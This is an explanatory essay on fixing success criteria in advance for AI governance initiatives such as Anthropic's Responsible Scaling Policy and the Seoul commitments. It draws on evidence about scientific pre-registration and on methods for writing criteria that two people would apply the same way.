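# Fixing success criteria in advance when judging AI governance initiatives

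## What is being judged, and what fixing criteria in advance means

Since 2023, companies, governments and funders have started many initiatives to govern artificial intelligence, such as voluntary promises, company safety policies, laws, summits and testing institutes. People often disagree afterwards about whether an initiative worked. One possible remedy comes from science, where researchers can write down what they expect to find, and how they will check it, before they collect any data. The equivalent in AI governance would be to state publicly, before the results are in, what would count as success or failure for an initiative.

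A disagreement of this sort arose in February 2026 over Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) describes how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and limit those risks. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the policy implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its ability to build stronger models. Version 3.0, dated 24 February, no longer included that commitment. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

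Anthropic (2026) gave its Responsible Scaling Policy a mixed grade. The policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies, but it had produced little consensus about the risks. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, listed three original goals of such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and added that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He had some reason to think the pause mattered, since the company had called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its description of the policy for the British government. Nobody had fixed in 2023 what the policy would have to achieve to count as having worked, so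 in 2026 each side could judge it by its own standard.

### What the initiatives ask for

The White House commitments of July 2023 are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make. Seven companies signed at first. Eight more followed that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records, and Apple joined in 2024. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight parts. Signatories promised to:

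- red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour), using outside experts as well as staff
- work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could run as his own
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance by watermarking
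- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as whether a company published a report with a major new model. It is much harder to say what would count as breaking a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July text set no deadlines and was to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Where it mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the text had no enforcement mechanism, although a company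 that broke its public commitments might face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceptive practices. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no "decidable criteria" in the text when they set out to score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, so they had to turn it into thirty yes-or-no indicators themselves.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that others joined by February 2025. Each company had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework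 had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not name anyone outside the companies to make that assessment.

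A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's RSP was the first. By early 2026, eleven other companies had followed, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not ready.

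Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer may deploy it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to extract the coaching, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot manage both should neither deploy nor keep the model. Such a commitment is attractive partly because people can accept it without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades off expects the commitment to require little more than some testing.

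The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger protections. Some thresholds are much easier to check than others, even within one document. Under version 1.0 of the RSP, a model could reach the third safety level (ASL-3) in two ways. One was a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks that test for early signs of a model copying itself and surviving on its own. The other was that access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, but the policy gave no number for that increase.

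Frameworks may also contain an escape clause, which lets a company set a commitment aside, for instance when a competitor doesn't match it. The evaluation group METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, suggested such a clause from the start. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the clause let a developer keep scaling if it judged that other developers' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had no other way left to stop them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

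Laws have since built on the frameworks. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says on its transparency pages that it now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP (at version 3.3 by the end of May 2026) remains voluntary. Judging the RSP therefore doesn't establish whether Anthropic obeys the law, and a company can drop a voluntary promise without changing its legal duties.

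### The parts of a registration

Scientists who pre-register a study deposit a dated record of their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. Readers can then tell a prediction that came true from an explanation thought of afterwards. The same idea applies to governance. A criterion is a written statement of what observers must see, by when and on what evidence, for an initiative to count as a success or failure. A registration is a dated, public record of criteria, made before the results are known.

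A complete registration has eight parts. The Seoul commitments are a useful test because they come closer to a complete registration than most AI initiatives do, but still have large gaps.

| Part | What it settles | In the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the initiative should bring about | Companies manage severe risks and show how |
| Observable | What someone can look at to check | A published safety framework |
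| Threshold | How much is enough | Open: no minimum level of detail, no minimum number of companies |
| Date | When the check takes place | The Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Evidence source | Which records count | Mostly public documents, with exceptions for sensitive material |
| Judge | Who decides | Nobody named |
| Amendment rule | How the terms may change | Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons |
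| Implication | What a pass or a fail would mean | Open |

(The threshold in a criterion is the amount that counts as enough. It has nothing to do with how capable a model is, unlike a capability threshold.)

People tend to specify only the first few parts. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state the goal and what evidence would be enough to show completion, which roughly covers the claim, the observable and the threshold. In September 2023, METR thought it realistic to hope that "more than one AI developer" would have adopted a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. That statement includes a number and a rough date, but METR named no judge, and two readers could easily disagree about what counts as "reasonably strong".

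*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) also came close to fixing criteria in advance. Published shortly before the Paris summit, it listed three outcomes that would make the summit a success: a secure future for the series of summits, senior-level engagement from both the United States and China, and progress on earlier safety commitments. Most commentators don't publish such a list beforehand. But the paper did not specify how senior a delegation had to be, or what to conclude if the summit delivered two of the three outcomes.

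The implication is probably the easiest part to forget, and the February dispute suffered because nobody had stated one in advance. Even if everyone had agreed that the RSP failed, they could have concluded that Anthropic's promises are unreliable, that no company can keep a burdensome promise while its rivals race ahead, or merely that the first draft had design flaws. People drew all of these conclusions from the same event. Each leads to a different next step, respectively trusting the company less, pushing for regulation, or writing a better policy, and only a statement made beforehand could have tied the event to one of them.

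### Keeping a promise, making a good one, and reducing risk

Much of the argument over the RSP mixed together three questions. Did Anthropic keep its promise? Was it a good promise to make? Did it reduce risk?

Judging whether a company kept a promise means comparing its words with its conduct, which is harder when the words change. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which, by its own account, the requirements would have become very hard to meet alone. According to Mowshowitz, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who in 2023 had called the conditions for a pause "very clear", maintained that he had meant only that it was clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they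 can change the commitment at any time. Reading the 2023 text more closely won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what "commitment" means when its maker can amend it.

Whether the promise was a good one is a separate question, and the two camps were closer on it than their tone suggested. Karnofsky argued that the old policy pointed toward protecting model weights from state-backed hackers within about two years, which he thought impossible without something like a long pause, and that pausing unilaterally would have been a mistake. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is among Anthropic's sharpest critics, agreed that the old policy was unworkable. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word.

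Judging whether an initiative reduced risk requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) in certain dangerous areas better than they would have without something very like the RSP. His testimony is informed, but he is an insider with no comparison group, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A company can also keep a promise fully without changing what it does. Anthropic noted in 2023 that its measures for deploying current models overlapped substantially with what it had already promised the White House, so full compliance with that part of the RSP might reflect very little new behaviour. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues want companies to publish reports showing whether their commitments changed how they acted. Even if behaviour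 did change, that is evidence of lower risk only if the new behaviour works.

Whoever sets a criterion therefore has to state which question it is meant to answer. "Each signatory publishes a framework by February 2025" tests whether signatories kept their promise, but meeting it would not show whether the frameworks were any good.

### Registering a standard and binding oneself

An observer who registers a standard in advance commits to a way of judging later events, whereas a company that binds itself commits to a course of action. The debate about the RSP was mostly about the second kind of commitment, with the company compared to Odysseus, tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself in this way, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Habryka reports that employees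 told him on more than a dozen occasions that it had.

Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments help only when their writers anticipate the future well. When the writers guess wrong, the company finds it harder to do the right thing, and staff start following rules to the letter when they no longer see the purpose. This is a serious argument against binding actions, but it has much less force against registering a standard. Suppose an observer had written in 2023, "I will call the RSP a success if, by February 2026, five other companies have similar frameworks and at least one law requires them." On the facts that Williams and Freund report, the RSP would have passed. Another observer might have written, "I will call it a failure if Anthropic withdraws the pause promise before any law imposes one." The RSP would have failed that test. Neither statement would have directly stopped Anthropic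 from revising anything. The two observers would still disagree about which outcome matters more, but no one could accuse either of choosing a standard to fit the result.

Version 3.0 moves some way from binding toward registering. It introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade openly, though Williams and Freund say this means grading its own homework. Some goals are more demanding than others. One is to develop an automated way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that surpasses the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which provides a comparison for judging the result. Another is to "launch" ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic could meet even if the projects made no progress.

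### Who might register, and why

An outside observer has no control over the initiative and records criteria in advance mainly to be believed later, or to avoid shifting her own standards. Mowshowitz did this in passing. He expects Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and he promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at a significant sacrifice to itself. His promise has an observable, a judge and an implication, but it has no date, and "extended" could mean a month or a year.

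Fixing criteria in advance appeals to a company because it puts pressure on the company itself. Karnofsky's first goal for these policies was to create a "forcing function", in which people inside the company work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a public standard. But a company that writes its own criteria has a reason to aim low, because it also suffers the consequences of missing them. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first RSP if he had expected people to treat loosening it later as dishonourable. Anyone who wants companies to register demanding criteria has to take that reaction into account.

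Funders pay before the results exist and must later decide whether to pay more. If a funder and a grantee agree on criteria at the outset, both can refer to them when the grant comes up for renewal, and it is harder for either to redescribe a disappointing project as the one they had wanted all along. The grantee needs the renewal, so it has an interest in criteria that it can pass. The funder may share that interest, since a failed grant means that its decision to fund the project failed too.

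## What pre-registration has and has not achieved in science

Scientists adopted pre-registration to deal with a problem that arises even when nobody cheats. Suppose a researcher tests a drug that does nothing, and measures one outcome, such as blood pressure after six months. By convention, she calls the result statistically significant if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. She therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, an apparent success due to luck.

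If she measures ten outcomes, she has ten chances to be lucky. Each outcome has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so if the outcomes are independent, the chance that all k of them show nothing is 0.95^k. That gives

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^k

For k = 10 this is 1 − 0.599, or about 40%. It is 23% for five outcomes and 64% for twenty. If she reports only the outcome that worked, her readers will think a useless drug had a 5% chance of giving her a success, when the chance was actually about 40%.

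Real outcomes usually overlap (people whose blood pressure happens to fall also tend to have fewer strokes), which brings the figure down. But she can also stop collecting data when the result looks good, leave out unusual participants, or try a different statistical model. P-hacking means making such choices in light of the data until the result passes the 5% test. HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed afterwards as a prediction.

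With registration, the researcher can name one primary outcome in advance, which brings the chance of a false positive back to 5%. Or she can register all ten outcomes, so that readers know how many tests she ran and can demand stronger evidence from each. If every test has to pass at 0.5% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is again about 5%. Nosek, Beck and colleagues point out in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* that the stated 5% holds only for a single planned test.

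Medical researchers were the first to register trials. Psychologists became interested after 2011, when a leading journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing the future. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot recount in *Study preregistration* (2019) that Bem's methods were much like those of other psychologists, so critics began to worry that much ordinary psychology was just as unreliable.

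### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), a study of 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had entered their outcomes in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

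This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. Researchers compared their drug with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later drugs did not simply face tougher competition. Drug companies helped to sponsor or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the funding institute had become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot infer a cause from their design.

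Timing is also a problem. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so many of them probably registered after work had begun.

Kaplan and Irvin's findings within the later trials are more persuasive than the headline comparison, because they don't depend on comparing trials from the 1980s with trials from the 2000s. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to pick their outcome at the end, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the 57% of the earlier period. Some of the twelve benefits may have been real, but chance alone would be expected to produce some significant results when trials test many outcomes.

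### Checking papers against their plans

A registered plan constrains its author only if somebody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its registered plan, looking for outcome switching, which means dropping or adding outcomes without declaring the change. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change, but 58 of the 67 trials broke them. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

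The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors disclosed the change, because there are often good reasons for one. The team itself added two outcomes late in its own study and disclosed them. But authors declared only about 14% of their new outcomes.

Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. Although the registry entries were public and the journals had promised to enforce them, outsiders still had to do the checking, which took between one and seven hours per trial.

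COMPare measured how often authors departed from their plans, but a departure does not make a result false. An earlier review that the team cites found eight studies that examined whether switching outcomes had favoured significant results, and in half the trials it had.

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first papers to earn a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans, either because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details such as a sample size. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plan completely and 1 disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that their authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

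These were early attempts, and some of the deviations were tiny. One team had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and reported it. But the count probably understates the problem in another way, because Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to contradict the paper. One plan listed possible predictors for a statistical model without specifying the model, so the model in the paper could hardly conflict with it. A researcher who writes a loose plan will therefore look more faithful to it than one who commits to exact numbers.

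### Registration with and without a detailed plan

If vague plans constrain nobody, they should also do little to prevent p-hacking. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, tested this in economics. Economists can register a trial without explaining how they will analyse it, or they can add a pre-analysis plan that sets out which hypotheses they will test and how. Brodeur and colleagues gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials before they ended, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

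One method was to compare how many results fell just short of the significance threshold with how many fell just past it. If researchers report everything honestly, the two numbers should be about equal. A surplus just past the threshold suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant, which is called p-hacking, or that journals rejected the near misses. Registration alone made no detectable difference to these patterns. Registration with a pre-analysis plan was associated with less p-hacking and less publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish mainly positive results.

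Nobody assigned economists at random to write plans, so careful researchers may be more likely both to write one and to avoid p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues also warn about making plans compulsory, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim at it. Researchers may treat a compulsory plan as a formality, so it may not be the sign of care that a voluntary plan can be.

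Mandates have not produced full compliance in medicine either. Major medical journals began requiring registration in the early 2000s, yet *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pooled 19 studies, estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose only from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

### Registered reports

A registered report is a stricter form of pre-registration in which a journal reviews the study before the data are collected. The researcher submits her hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can demand changes. If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that she follows the plan. The reviewers check this when the study is finished. Authors and editors then have much less reason to prefer one result over another.

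Scheel and colleagues, in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Some of the 52-percentage-point gap may not be due to bias. Researchers often use registered reports to repeat earlier studies that they have reason to doubt. When Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications, the share of registered reports with positive results rose only to 50%, according to the preprint of *An excess of positive results*. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they think are unlikely to be confirmed, since the journal will publish negative results, and excluding replications would not correct for that.

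Ordinary pre-registration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The proportion of positive results was almost identical. The paper discusses three earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz, Toth and colleagues, and Scheel and colleagues, which all found a difference.

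| Comparison | Registered group | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary pre-registration only | 69% | 68% |

The figure for ordinary papers varies from 66% to 96%, which suggests that it depends heavily on how researchers count. Scheel and colleagues took one hypothesis per paper. Van den Akker and colleagues took the planned hypotheses from the pre-registered studies, but counted nearly every statistical result in the ordinary ones because they expected the hypotheses there to be hard to identify. They acknowledge that minor results are probably less likely to be significant than the result a paper is built around. Their method could therefore have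 lowered the figure for ordinary papers and hidden a real difference between these and the pre-registered studies, so the evidence doesn't establish that only registered reports make a difference.

The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of how many participants were needed. Writing a plan may make people plan better, or people who plan well may be more likely to pre-register.

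*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity, which goes against the worry that planning makes research dull. Pick, Takola and colleagues recently reviewed the evidence across fields in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, and call it mixed for ordinary pre-registration and much clearer for registered reports. That seems right, although the evidence for registered reports is also observational.

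### A paper about rigour that misdescribed its own plan

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues that seemed to vindicate the pre-registration movement. Four laboratories had produced 16 new findings using large samples, pre-registration and open methods, and had then tried to replicate them. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The team included Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration. The researchers stated that they had pre-registered all their analyses.

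In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer showed that the project had begun as a test of the "decline effect". One of the researchers suspected that studying an effect could make it shrink, and the registered plan was designed to detect this. The data did not support the idea. The team moved most of those results to a supplement and built the paper around the replication rate, which the plan did not mention.

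In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2023) went through the project's public files. They included a 2018 plan for an analysis that ended up in the appendix and a 2019 plan for analyses that did not appear in the paper. The team added the files containing the main results about a year later.

The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. In its notice, the journal listed the false statements about pre-registration and said that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The authors said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). One of the critics disputed that description in a comment on a later post by Jessica, arguing that the paper had obscured the original study's purpose.

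People have drawn opposite lessons from the episode. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), Jessica, a reviewer in the journal's investigation, came away doubting that such practices do much good and worrying that a few rituals can pass for solid science. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), a post on the Market Design blog, notes that registration revealed that the criteria for success had changed. Both lessons are reasonable. Without the dated files, Bak-Coleman and Devezer could hardly have proved their case. But the files were public all along, and the paper still passed peer review with a false statement that anyone could have checked by following a link.

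### Whether a registered test is worth running

Some critics think the movement has been working on the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues reject two arguments for pre-registration. The first is that it makes statistical tests more informative by controlling error rates. They answer that a test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it. If a psychologist tests a vague theory of willpower by timing how long people squeeze a handgrip, fixing the analysis in advance won't tell her whether squeezing a handgrip has anything to do with willpower. The second argument is that pre-registration encourages researchers to think harder about their theories, but Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect it to lead to better ones.

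Wagenmakers, in *The Pros and Cons of Preregistration*, defends the practice because people are prone to hindsight bias and motivated reasoning. Without a record, researchers don't notice that they are picking the hypothesis that fits the data, whether their theories are good or bad. Lakens (2025) approvingly quotes a description of most criticisms of pre-registration as "half-baked". Gelman argues, in a comment on Jessica's post, that pre-registration can improve good science but can't make bad science good.

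Szollosi and colleagues are right that registration can't rescue a badly chosen test, but this is mostly an objection to overselling it. Nosek and colleagues make the more modest claim that registration shows readers which analyses the researchers planned. It does so whether or not the theory is good, provided that somebody checks. The evidence on sample sizes gives a little support to the weak version, at least for study planning. There is much less reason to think that registration improves theories.

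### Applying this to AI governance

The objection about theory matters at least as much in governance. An observer who had registered the criterion that the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks would still need to argue separately that such frameworks make a catastrophe less likely, and that argument could easily be the weakest part of her case.

Choosing criteria after the fact may do even more harm in governance than in science. The researcher in the drug example at least knows that each test has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. Nobody sets such a limit on the indicators people use to judge an AI initiative, and many of them would probably improve anyway as companies grow and hire more safety staff. Suppose an initiative changes nothing, and each of ten independent indicators has a 20% chance of improving regardless. The chance that its defenders can cite at least one improvement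 is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Critics have the same advantage, since with ten indicators they can probably find one that got worse. If a criterion had been fixed in 2023, neither side of the dispute over Anthropic's policy could have picked its own afterwards.

A registered criterion would not have given anyone an error rate for the Seoul commitments, however. The 5% error rate in a drug trial describes what would happen over many repetitions, and Kaplan and Irvin compared 55 trials, but the Seoul summit happened only once. Researchers also assign patients to a drug at random, so a difference between the groups is evidence that the drug caused it, whereas nobody randomly assigned companies to sign the commitments. A registered criterion can establish what happened after they signed, but policy evaluation methods are needed to find out whether signing caused it.

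A company can read the criteria by which others will judge it and change its behavior in response, whereas a patient's blood pressure does not change because a trial names it as the primary outcome. If the criterion asks for a published framework but sets no minimum standard, a company can meet it with a few pages of generalities. The company might also write a serious framework that it would not otherwise have written, which would be a benefit of the criterion. Research on pre-registration offers little help in predicting which will happen, though Brodeur and colleagues warn that what holds for voluntary pre-registration may not hold when it is compulsory.

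The procedures of pre-registration transfer to AI governance better than its statistics do. COMPare suggests that whoever registers a criterion should also arrange for someone to check it, rather than assume that the institution that endorsed the rules will enforce them. Registered reports suggest involving both sides early. Before the Paris summit, a journal or funder could have asked supporters and critics of the Seoul commitments to review the criteria, and promised to publish the verdict whichever way it went. Critics who thought that publishing a framework proves very little could then have said so while there was still time to choose a better test.

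## How to write a criterion that two people would apply the same way

At the Seoul summit, Elon Musk's company xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It published a draft made up largely of placeholders that month and a fuller version in August, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher counts only the August version as the promised framework, which makes it six months late. A defender of xAI could point to the February draft and say the company met the deadline. Both sides can see the documents and their dates, and would disagree only about whether a draft full of gaps is "a safety framework". The Seoul text listed what a framework had to contain, including thresholds for severe risks, but not how complete or detailed each part had to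 be.

Forecasters often run into this problem because they can't score a prediction until they agree on whether it came true. They test a question by imagining a reader who knows every future fact, including private ones, but doesn't know what the author had in mind. The question is clear enough if she could answer yes or no without asking what the author meant, and otherwise it needs rewriting. Decision analysts call this the clairvoyance test, after the clairvoyant that Ronald Howard of Stanford imagined for this purpose.

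Many of the capability thresholds in safety frameworks are too vague for even a reader who knew all the facts to apply. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If the reader knew that 3% of novices would succeed with the model and 1% without it, she still couldn't say whether the model is High.

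### Resolution criteria

Forecasting platforms attach resolution criteria to each question. These are the fine print that tells whoever resolves the question (decides the answer) how to do it. For "xAI will publish a safety framework by the Paris summit", they might read:

- **Event:** xAI's website carries a document that gives a measurable threshold for at least two severe risks and states what xAI will do if a model crosses each one.
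- **Source:** the copy of the page saved by the Internet Archive.
- **Date:** the end of 11 February 2025, in Paris.
- **Edge cases:** a document marked "draft" counts if it meets the other conditions. A heading with a promise to fill it in later does not count as a threshold.

The rule about drafts could just as well have gone the other way. It only matters that someone chose it before xAI published anything.

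A criterion has to name the exact document it draws on, because organisations often publish several that define similar things differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If an observer predicted "a catastrophe by OpenAI's own standards", an accident that killed 200 people could count under the second document but not the first.

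### "A serious possibility"

Authors often don't notice that their wording is vague, because everyone in the room has agreed to it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

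Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". A committee could approve that wording with one member taking it to mean a 10% increase and another a tenfold increase. They would discover the disagreement only when they had to judge a model that fell between the two.

Kent wanted to tie each phrase to a range of numbers, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. Some of his colleagues resisted because they thought numbers implied more precision than the evidence allowed. People raise the same objection to safety thresholds, but I think they are confusing criteria with estimates. A criterion set at 65% only specifies where the line is, whereas an estimate of 65% implies some knowledge of the world.

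### Measuring agreement

The author of a criterion can repeat Kent's experiment before publishing it. She gives two people the criterion and the same set of cases, has them decide each case separately, and compares the answers. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because two people who flipped coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

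kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each judge whether companies kept 40 commitments, and they agree on 30. Observed agreement is 30/40, or 0.75. If each coder marks half of the commitments as kept, then by chance both would say "kept" a quarter of the time and "broken" another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved, which here is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, or half. A kappa of 1 means they always agreed, and a kappa of 0 means they did no better than chance.

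The same agreement on 30 out of 40 commitments can be much less impressive when both coders pass most of them. If each coder marks 80% of the commitments as kept, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. A lenient criterion for AI commitments produces mostly passes, and two coders who pass nearly everything will seem to agree even if they can't tell the hard cases apart.

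A criterion for a single future event applies to only one case, so its author has to test it on others. For a promise to report on "significant" new models, she could take twenty past releases and ask two coders which ones the promise would have covered. She can then fix the words that led them to disagree.

Two people can apply a criterion the same way even when it measures the wrong thing. For example, two coders who count every document with "framework" in its title will reach a kappa of 1, but their count doesn't measure safety. Researchers call this agreement reliability, and they call a measure valid if it captures what it is supposed to. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identifies six measurement problems in companies' frameworks and recommends changes to improve both reliability and validity.

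### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it admitted that pre-set capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, since a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to someone doing it. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this uncertainty about risk the "zone of ambiguity".

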